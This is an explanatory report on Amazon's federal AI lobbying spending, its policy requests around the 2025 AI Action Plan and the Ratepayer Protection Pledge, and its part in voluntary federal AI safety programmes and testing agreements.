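# Amazon's US AI lobbying and federal policy positions

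## How much does Amazon spend on lobbying, and how much of it concerns AI?

Amazon spent about $17.73 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025). It is among the largest corporate lobbying spenders in the United States. Amazon lobbies on artificial intelligence (AI) as a seller of computing power, a developer of AI models and an investor in another developer, Anthropic, but the total also covered work on postal rates, drones, tax and food benefits. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much went to AI, because the law does not require companies to split the total by subject.

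Most of Amazon's stake in AI is in Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and sells access to Amazon's own Nova models and those of other developers. AWS had sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Its operating income was $17.77 billion. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the whole company, so AWS earned more than 60 percent of the operating profit on less than a quarter of the sales.

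Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2026 to expect $220 billion in capital spending for the year, most of it on AI, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, Associated Press, 2026). The figure includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is large enough to move its results by itself. A pretax gain of $9.5 billion on the stake in the third quarter of 2025 was the main reason Amazon gave for the fall in net income a year later. Federal decisions about Anthropic can therefore affect Amazon indirectly. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline (*Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, Axios, 2026).

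### What the law makes public

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation with its own lobbyists must send Congress a disclosure report (form LD-2) every quarter. The organisation gives a single figure for its lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and fills in a separate page for each general issue area, such as trade or taxes. Each page lists the specific issues and bills, the chambers and agencies the organisation contacted, and the lobbyists who did the work.

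The lobbying disclosure form has no line for spending by issue or for the organisation's position on a bill. Some filers volunteer that they lobbied "in support of" something, but Amazon generally writes "issues related to". Totals from two companies are only roughly comparable because filers may choose among three accounting methods. One is based on the disclosure act and two on the tax code, and one of the tax-code definitions includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public.

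Indirect lobbying is advocacy by trade associations and other groups that a company funds. Amazon uses the term in its political engagement statement and adds that it may not agree with every position these groups take. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The best-known preemption proposal in AI policy is a state AI law moratorium, which would bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years.

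### The totals

Amazon's lobbying spending changes little from quarter to quarter. Amazon spent $4.46 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative (2025), a data company that tracks the filings, and $4.35 million in the third, according to a later notice from Quiver Quantitative (2025). Amazon's fourth-quarter filing, *Lobbying Report* (2026), gives $4.59 million. Quiver Quantitative (2026) recorded $4.38 million for the first quarter of 2026.

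The news site Axios compares the big technology companies' lobbying spending each quarter. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon ranked second, behind Meta and ahead of Google (Axios, 2025). The order was the same in three other Axios reports: *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

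| Federal lobbying, $ million | Amazon | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 4.46 | 5.8 | 3.2 | – | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | 4.35 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | 4.59 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 4.38 | 7.1 | 2.9 | about 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Q2 2026 | below 5.99 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 | nearly 2 | 1.2 |

The Microsoft figure for early 2026 was calculated by subtraction from the company's total for the first half of the year, which was about $5 million according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Amazon's figure for the second quarter of 2026 is only an upper limit. Axios reports that Meta spent more than any other technology company that quarter, so Amazon must have spent less than Meta's $5.99 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk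 antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most of any Big Tech firm in the third quarter, so Amazon's upper limit for that quarter is $5.9 million. Amazon's own filings for those two quarters give the exact amounts.

Lobbying spending by the specialist AI companies is growing much faster, from a lower base. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. But Anthropic's $3.1 million in 2025 was less than Amazon spent in any single quarter in the table with a known Amazon total.

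Amazon puts its federal lobbying spending for 2025 at about $17.73 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg figure of $17.89 million, behind Meta at $26.29 million and ahead of Alphabet, Google's parent, at $13.10 million. (Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.) The reason for the $160,000 gap, which is under 1 percent, is unclear. Other tallies differ by more. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists Alphabet at $5.3 million, while Axios lists Google at $3.57 million. A count that adds filings by subsidiaries or outside lobbying firms could be higher than one that uses a single report per company. That might also explain Amazon's two totals, but it is a guess.

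In addition to its federal spending, Amazon reports spending about $9.66 million on government relations in the states and Washington, D.C., in 2025, more than a third of the combined total. This matters for AI because so much AI legislation has come from the states.

### The fourth-quarter 2025 filing, page by page

Amazon's lobbying report for October to December 2025 runs to 24 pages and covers 22 issue areas. AI appears by name in four of them, and at least three more contain entries that bear on the AI business without using the term.

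| Issue area | What Amazon listed | Agencies on the same page |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer issues | AI safety, AI research and development, the CREATE AI Act | Commerce, NIST, Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), National Economic Council, Federal Trade Commission, General Services Administration (GSA), Trade Representative, Food and Drug Administration, Consumer Product Safety Commission, Justice, Treasury |
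| Homeland security | AI, within a list of cybersecurity issues; the 2025 and 2026 defence authorisation acts | Commerce, NIST, OSTP, National Economic Council, National Security Council, White House Office, Homeland Security, Treasury, Federal Reserve, Federal Trade Commission, GSA |
| Computer industry | Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act | Defense, Commerce, NIST, OSTP, National Security Council, Office of Management and Budget, GSA, Small Business Administration, Homeland Security |
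| Government issues | "Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023" | Executive Office of the President, White House Office, GSA, Small Business Administration, Veterans Affairs |
| Copyright and patents | NO FAKES Act | Patent and Trademark Office, Copyright Office, Commerce, Trade Representative, Customs, Homeland Security, Justice, State, National Economic Council |
| Trade | Export controls, domestic semiconductor manufacturing, the ENFORCE Act | Trade Representative, Commerce, State, Treasury, National Economic Council, National Security Council, Customs, Homeland Security, OSTP, Patent and Trademark Office |
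| Environment | Grid reliability, carbon-free energy, the SPEED Act | Energy, Interior, Environmental Protection Agency |

All seven pages also list the Senate and the House. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department's standards agency.

The bills cover a range of subjects. The CREATE AI Act would set up a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers, which cloud companies might well supply. The Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act is meant to stop a few large vendors from dominating the Pentagon's purchases of cloud and AI services. The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. The SPEED Act would shorten federal environmental reviews, which clearly matters to a company building data centres, although Amazon lists the bill next to its climate pledge. Amazon describes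 the ENFORCE Act as a draft without a number; a 2024 bill of that name would have let the Commerce Department restrict exports of AI systems.

These entries are rough labels, and the one under government issues contains a small error. Amazon gives the "Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023" a public law number that belongs to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, which became law in December 2022.

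The issue descriptions also change little from quarter to quarter. The sentence on AI safety and the CREATE AI Act is identical in Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025, Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second, and the fourth-quarter filing. In the second quarter, Amazon replaced "copyright reform and artificial intelligence" on its copyright page with the NO FAKES Act and added the Pentagon cloud bill to its computer industry page.

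The fourth-quarter report does not mention preemption of state law, state AI laws, or a moratorium. By contrast, Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, charges that Amazon is among the firms pushing for a blanket federal override of state AI laws.

The silence is weak evidence against that charge, though, because "artificial intelligence safety" or the name of a large bill could cover a conversation about preemption. In its second-quarter 2025 filing, Amazon listed H.R. 1, the budget bill whose House version contained a state AI law moratorium, on the page for taxes and did not say which provisions it had discussed. It could have made the same entry whether it lobbied hard for the moratorium or cared only about the bill's tax provisions. The first-quarter 2026 filing is similarly broad, with entries such as implementation of the 2026 defence authorisation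 act and a draft intelligence authorisation bill for 2027.

### Why no AI share can be calculated

Dividing the $4.59 million equally among the 22 issue areas does not give a meaningful estimate of AI spending. It would assign about $830,000 to the four areas that name AI, or about $1.46 million if the copyright, trade and environment pages were added, but it would give postal rates the same weight as trade. The pages that name AI also cover other subjects. AI safety, for example, shares a page with stolen goods, data breaches and product safety, so the Food and Drug Administration's presence on that page does not mean Amazon discussed AI with it.

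Federal lobbying forms don't require companies to break down their spending by bill. If they did, they would show how much Amazon spent on each bill, but not which side it took. On the Pentagon cloud bill, for instance, Amazon might have objected to new conditions on large vendors or welcomed a chance to win work from Microsoft.

Watchdog groups get around the problem by using other measures. POGO adds up the entire lobbying budgets of companies whose main business is AI, which is reasonable for OpenAI but would be misleading for Amazon. Issue One also counts lobbyists, whatever they work on. It counted 324 paid for by six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) in the second quarter of 2026. Another common method is to count the organisations or lobbyists whose filings mention AI. This can show how widely interest in AI has spread, but Amazon's count would be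 the same whether AI made up 2 percent of its lobbying or 80 percent.

### Campaign money

Lobbying totals leave out campaign contributions, which Amazon reports separately. In its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement*, the company says it made no federal contributions to parties, campaigns or 527 organisations (tax-exempt political groups) in 2025. It also says it made no federal or state independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

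The declaration covers only company money, so it excludes Amazon's political action committee, which gives to candidates using voluntary contributions from employees and shareholders. It does not rule out contributions to state politicians, which Amazon made. It also does not cover gifts other than lobbying or campaign money, such as Amazon's donation to the new White House ballroom. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Amazon wrote that it had not reviewed construction plans or entered into any agreement related to that donation.

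The declaration also stops at the end of 2025, before the midterm campaign in which AI companies became large political donors, so it does not show whether Amazon has since given to an AI super PAC. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so a direct gift from Amazon would be listed under the company's name, but a gift routed through a non-profit group might not be.

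## What has Amazon asked the federal government to do about AI?

Amazon's lobbying reports list bills and subjects but seldom give its position on them. Its requests are clearer in the comment it sent the White House in March 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan. Amazon asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, faster approval of power and data-centre projects, help with the science of testing AI models, international standards, AI training for workers, and more use of AI and cloud computing in government. Most of these requests have some counterpart in the plan, which the administration published that July. Amazon's response to the plan focused mainly on energy, as did a speech one of its policy executives gave in Washington a year later.

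### The comment and the plan

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a federal AI plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, quotes Amazon's comment and compares seven companies' submissions with the finished plan. The news site PYMNTS summarised Amazon's requests in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The law firm Arnold & Porter outlines the plan's overall contents in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

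In the table, "adopted" means only that the plan contains a matching measure.

| Amazon's request | Nearest measure in the July 2025 plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Keep federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules | Partly adopted |
| Faster permits for data centres and energy projects | Exemptions from environmental review, faster permits | Adopted |
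| Nuclear power and better transmission | Priority for reliable and new power sources, including nuclear; upgrades to power lines | Adopted |
| Support for the science of evaluating models | Federal work on measuring and evaluating models | Adopted |
| More AI and cloud computing in federal agencies | Faster federal adoption of AI | Adopted |
| AI training for workers, more AI researchers and engineers | Workforce development | Adopted in outline |
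| International standards that make national rules compatible | US leadership in international governance bodies | Partly adopted |
| Access to chips | Stronger enforcement of export controls | Unclear |

According to Dinesh, Amazon called diverging state standards a "substantial risk" to businesses and asked Congress or the administration to replace the "patchwork". The paper treats the funding condition in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) as effectively preemption. That seems too strong, because a state that loses federal money keeps its law, and companies still have to obey it. The administration also wrote in the plan that Washington should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws", provided those laws do not unduly restrict innovation. The administration would generally need Congress to override state law broadly.

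Amazon did better on permits. The administration promised new exemptions under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It also planned to bring data centres and their power supply into FAST-41, a process for coordinating federal permits on large projects, and to explore a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. But Amazon was one of at least six companies asking for faster permits, and according to Dinesh, the specific legal tools came from others, with OpenAI suggesting the environmental exemptions and Meta the water permit.

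Part of the energy chapter was potentially unfavourable to data-centre owners. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, the administration wanted to investigate new ways for large power users to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. The trade publication Utility Dive interpreted this as allowing for possible limits on data centres at those times.

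Amazon asked for federal support to "advance the science behind capability evaluations, for national security risks". Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping to carry out a cyberattack. The plan assigned such work to NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. Providing money and expertise for better tests would not create a legal duty to pass them. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had drawn this distinction in response to an earlier Amazon appeal, in *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'*. It was happy for Amazon to help design safety standards but objected to any company being "the sole judge in its own case". It wanted outside evaluators to decide whether a company had met the standards, and a government with the power to order changes if it had not.

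Some of the requests came close to advertising Amazon's own services. Amazon urged agencies to move from older, on-site data centres to AI and the cloud, which AWS sells. It has since announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, some of it for secret and top-secret work. According to NEI Magazine, Amazon said the investment supports the plan's priorities.

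Amazon wanted workers to get practical instruction in using AI, and it wanted more advanced researchers and engineers. It also hoped the United States would lead international work on standards, so that companies could meet different countries' rules without starting over in each. Standards came up again when Amazon, Google, IBM and Anthropic commented on a separate federal plan for AI research. The four companies also wanted steady research funding and more joint work between government, companies and universities, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025).

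### Copyright

PYMNTS lists fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, among the requests of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not among Amazon's. However, Amazon belongs to AI Progress, a coalition that also includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that sent the White House a comment devoted to copyright.

AI Progress (2025) asked the government to affirm that training AI on publicly available works is fair use. It argued that a model learns patterns and relationships from a work without using the protected expression, and that training does not compete with the original in the market. Many authors and publishers dispute both points. The coalition also opposed a statutory licence, under which the law would permit the use of works in return for set payments. It doubted that anyone could run such a scheme for billions of works, many of them anonymous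 or unclaimed.

The coalition's last recommendation, which went well beyond copyright, was to prohibit government efforts to make companies hand over or disclose source code, algorithms and datasets. Read literally, that could rule out a good deal of AI transparency law, including some rules written for safety.

The administration left the copyright question out of the plan. Amazon's membership shows that it supports a group making these arguments, but this is weaker evidence of its view than a request in its own name.

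### Amazon's reaction, and the question of influence

Amazon welcomed the plan in a short statement, mostly about infrastructure. It wrote that the United States "must prioritize the deployment of energy and infrastructure to support data center growth". It cited the more than $156 billion it had spent on data-centre infrastructure since 2011 and its plan to invest $20 billion in Pennsylvania, which it expected to create 1,250 skilled jobs directly. Its position on regulation was milder than in March. It said it was working "at the state and federal level" towards consistent standards and did not mention preemption.

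Amazon is one of Anthropic's large investors, but the two companies responded differently to the AI Action Plan. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of favourable responses, Anthropic asked for strong export controls and attention to catastrophic risks. Amazon's statement mentions neither. Anthropic also pointed out that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own comment, while Amazon said only that the plan's initiatives "closely align" with its existing efforts and investments.

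Dinesh argues that the similarities between the companies' requests and the Action Plan are no coincidence, in part because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to agencies writing regulations. The plan was a policy statement, so the White House could adopt or ignore any comment, including Amazon's.

The White House also had many other submissions to choose from. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, posted 10,068 responses. Microsoft and Google also complained about conflicting state rules, and nearly every large AI company wanted faster permits, so the White House would have received these requests even if Amazon had sent nothing. President Trump had set the direction before the call for comments opened, with a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

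A match between a request and the plan is better evidence of influence when the request is unusual. Meta's suggestion of a nationwide permit for data centres is a fairly good example because it is specific and the plan included something very similar. None of the passages Dinesh quotes from Amazon is as distinctive. The wording on the science of evaluations comes closest, but Anthropic had also asked for stronger federal testing. So Amazon may well have strengthened requests that many others were making, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

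### Chips, open models and AI bills

"Chip access" is the vaguest item in PYMNTS's summary of what Amazon wanted. It could mean rules on installing advanced chips in data centres abroad or the supply of chips in the US, and the two would require quite different policies.

Other companies were clearer. Google thought the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips, was too restrictive. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier, and Meta wanted an exemption for open-source models. Anthropic instead asked for tighter controls, including on Nvidia's H20, a chip that the rules then allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Dinesh does not place Amazon on either side, and Amazon's lobbying reports don't settle the question. Anthropic's view is not a reliable guide to Amazon's, because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic that also sells computing power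 around the world and may have different interests.

Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. The administration endorsed them in the plan. Dinesh credits Meta for the endorsement, having found no discussion of open-weight models in the comments from Amazon or the other large AI companies.

Amazon's lobbying in Congress is hard to sort by subject, but few of the bills it lobbies on have titles about AI. Using data from the research group OpenSecrets, Dinesh counted 7 out of 108 in 2024, compared with 30 out of 126 for Microsoft. The count leaves out bills on permits, energy or defence that may matter more to Amazon's AI business than the ones it includes.

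Amazon shows some signs of being wary of regulation in general. A PYMNTS article from the period when Congress was considering a freeze on state AI rules is headlined *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress*. That warning is too broad to show much about which federal rules Amazon would accept.

By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national regulatory framework for AI, according to the legal policy group WLF (2026). About five weeks after the release, Shannon Kellogg, the AWS vice president for public policy in the Americas, addressed a conference in the House of Representatives on AI, cyber and technology policy. Kellogg spoke about data centres and did not discuss the draft, testing of frontier models, export controls or open weights.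 Because the speech was on a different subject, the omission is weak evidence of Amazon's views on any of them.

### Electricity and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In *Remarks of Shannon Kellogg* (2026), Kellogg asked Congress for permitting reform, a modernised grid and regulatory certainty, preferably with support from both parties. Amazon had made much the same request in March 2025. Kellogg said that roughly 70 percent of US transmission lines are more than 25 years old and that new energy projects wait years for approval.

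By then, some politicians and communities wanted a moratorium on building data centres (separate from the moratorium on state AI laws). Kellogg argued that such bans "don't lower electric bills" and only delay investment.

Amazon's other answer to the complaint about bills is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which it signed at the White House on 4 March 2026 with Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to Trump (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, the companies guarantee that their data centres' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. They promise to:

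- build, bring or buy the new generation needed to meet their demand;
- pay for all the new power delivery infrastructure that their data centres require;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity;
- invest in local communities and coordinate with grid operators to make the grid more reliable.

The promise to pay for unused electricity matters because a utility has to build power stations and lines years before it expects a large data centre to open. Without such a promise, other customers could have to cover the cost if the data centre uses half the electricity its owner forecast, or never opens.

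The pledge is voluntary, and the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes it as self-commitment by the industry in place of new statutory mandates. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) reports that the pledge contains no specific new policies to help companies finance or build energy projects, and that much of the outcome depends on state and local regulators. Checking the central guarantee would be difficult because household bills also rise due to fuel prices, storms and the replacement of old equipment. A company could attribute an increase to one of these other causes, possibly correctly.

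In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called the pledge a much better approach than Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on new data centres. In the same release, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the commitments "establish an important baseline".

It is less clear whether the pledge changed what Amazon does. Kellogg said the company was already committed to the pledge's principles and had spent $1.8 billion in 2025 on grid equipment, network upgrades and water utility improvements. Kellogg also cited expected savings for other customers of $2 billion over two decades in Mississippi and $1 billion over 15 years at NIPSCO, a utility in northern Indiana. The savings are forecasts quoted by a company with a strong interest in them, and they depend on the data centres being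 built and on regulators passing the savings on.

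## Which federal AI safety programmes and pledges has Amazon joined?

Amazon joined both early federal efforts on AI safety, the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023 and the research consortium that NIST launched in February 2024. NIST still lists Amazon as a member. Its role in later efforts is smaller or unknown. It has not announced an agreement to let the government test its models before release, and it did not sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. All of these programmes are voluntary, and none gives the government the power to block a model.

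### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies agreed to the first set of commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), they promised to:

- test the security of their systems, partly with independent experts, to guard against major risks such as those to biosecurity and cybersecurity;
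- set up ways to report vulnerabilities in their systems;
- use digital watermarks to help people tell real images from AI-generated ones;
- report flaws and risks publicly, including effects on fairness and bias.

The commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Independent testing was probably the most demanding promise, but the words "in part" let each company do most of the testing itself.

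The White House presented the commitments as an immediate measure while it pushed for legislation. Almost three years later, members of Congress were still circulating a draft national framework. Amazon has praised the commitments as "forward-looking, flexible, and durable" best practices.

### The consortium at NIST

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was set up to bring outside organisations into the work of the AI Safety Institute, then a new unit of NIST. In its launch announcement, NIST said the consortium would unite AI developers and users, academics, government and industry researchers, and civil society groups. The first membership list, published by NIST (2024), includes Amazon.com, along with banks, universities and AI safety organisations such as Apollo Research.

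Any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to contribute could apply to join the consortium, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*. In its call for members, NIST asked for expertise in areas such as responsible AI, system design and AI metrology, the science of measuring what AI systems do. Those selected signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a legally binding contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, so membership does not mean that anyone in government has checked Amazon's models.

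When it joined, Amazon promised the institute $5 million in credits for computing power. The credits were meant to help develop tools for organisations to evaluate the safety of their foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models). Amazon was especially interested in methods for very large models and in testing for field-specific risks before deployment. The sum is slightly more than Amazon spends on federal lobbying in a typical quarter, although the credits probably cost Amazon less than their face value because AWS sells computing at a profit. It is unclear whether the institute ever used the credits.

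Little else is public about what Amazon has done in the consortium, and NIST's rules may be part of the reason. The current agreement allows members to describe their participation only in prescribed wording, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Amazon's 2024 announcement contains a nearly identical passage, so NIST probably supplied that wording too. The stated purpose has since changed from promoting "development of trustworthy AI and its responsible use" in Amazon's version to "innovative and secure development and use of AI" in the wording now required.

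The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The institute's consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader mission that includes promoting the adoption of AI and the use of US technology. NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that it had been fairly inactive. In its announcement, NIST said that more than 280 organisations had come together to develop guidelines and standards, but it did not name any finished ones.

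NIST has planned six task groups, which will work on:

- "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing and evaluating AI, which NIST will submit to the private-sector bodies that write standards;
- a tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI;
- gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation;
- weaknesses of language models that matter for intelligence analysis, such as faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information;
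- templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests;
- chemical and biological security, a subject that AISIC had also covered.

Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes but did not have to reapply. Amazon.com, Inc. is one of about 190 names on the membership list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. Accenture, AMD and Bank of America appeared on the 2024 list but are missing from the new one. NIST therefore seems to have removed members that did not renew, so Amazon probably signed the amendment. The list does not show which task groups Amazon has joined.

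### Testing models before release

Consortium members work on general methods for testing AI. A testing agreement is a bigger commitment, because the company gives the government access to its own models.

CAISI signed agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They cover evaluations before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testing these versions can reveal dangerous capabilities that someone might reach by getting round a model's refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports.

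Neither Amazon nor CAISI appears to have announced an agreement covering Amazon's models. AWS also sells models from companies that have agreements, including Anthropic, so the lack of one mainly concerns Amazon's own Nova models. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, said in June 2026 that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). That does not explain why Amazon has no announced agreement, but the lack of one will matter more if Amazon catches up.

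Outside these programmes, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to senior officials about security risks linked to Anthropic's most advanced models before the government restricted the models in June 2026, according to Austin Globe's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*.

Since the May agreements, CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A company might well feel differently about handing over an unreleased model if White House staff, rather than a standards agency, were directing the tests.

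### The August 2026 evaluation framework

The White House also worked on a broader procedure for reviewing frontier models (the most capable available) before release. In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an order on the subject. One concern, according to Fortune (2026), was that a future administration could easily make a voluntary procedure mandatory.

The administration issued an order on 2 June and set a 1 August deadline for the framework. Participating companies would submit models to the government up to 30 days before public release. The order rules out treating the framework as a mandatory licence or permit.

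On 4 August, officials reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*. The list, which came from unnamed sources, omits Amazon. It also omits Google, which had given the government pre-release access to one of its models only two weeks earlier. The list is therefore weak evidence that Amazon stayed away from the meeting, and even weaker evidence that it refused to take part in the reviews.

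The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon submits its models unless the government or the companies disclose who takes part. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

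Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
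2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from all of these teams and auditors.

The third layer is more specific than the 2023 promise of testing done "in part" by outsiders, because the auditor has to judge the company's whole system of controls. But the accord sets no penalties and no timeline, according to *This is a start* (Stan, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

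Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. It is unclear why Amazon did not sign, or whether it has signed since.

Twelve days earlier, Amazon had told Reuters that developers should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but it did not call for the industry to slow down, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). A Chinese report of the same statement, 李's *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (2026), adds that Amazon expected the industry to work with the government on suitable protections. Nothing in these remarks conflicts with the accord, and they came too early to explain Amazon's decision.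 In November, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026). His view on how to make AI safe does not explain the missing signature either.

Little can be inferred about a company's views from whether it signed. Microsoft's leadership had backed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower AI development, yet Microsoft did not sign. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had said that companies should assess and control the risks themselves, and both companies signed. Amazon had already been willing to sign agreements with this White House. It signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, and AWS signed a memorandum on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White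 House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*.

| Company | Among the first signatories in July 2023 | On NIST's consortium list, October 2026 | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the accord in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
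| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon is the only one of these eight companies that has no announced testing agreement and has not signed the accord. It could still have an unannounced agreement or be participating in the unpublished framework.

### Arguments for and against voluntary programmes

Supporters of voluntary programmes point out that the science of testing AI is young, and that a government needs the companies' help to develop good tests because they have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, made this case for the May agreements, arguing that "independent, rigorous measurement science" is essential to understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security. Voluntary work can also begin before Congress agrees on a law. According to Basu (2026),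 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Unlike Amodei's, Sacks's remark treats self-regulation as an achievement in its own right.

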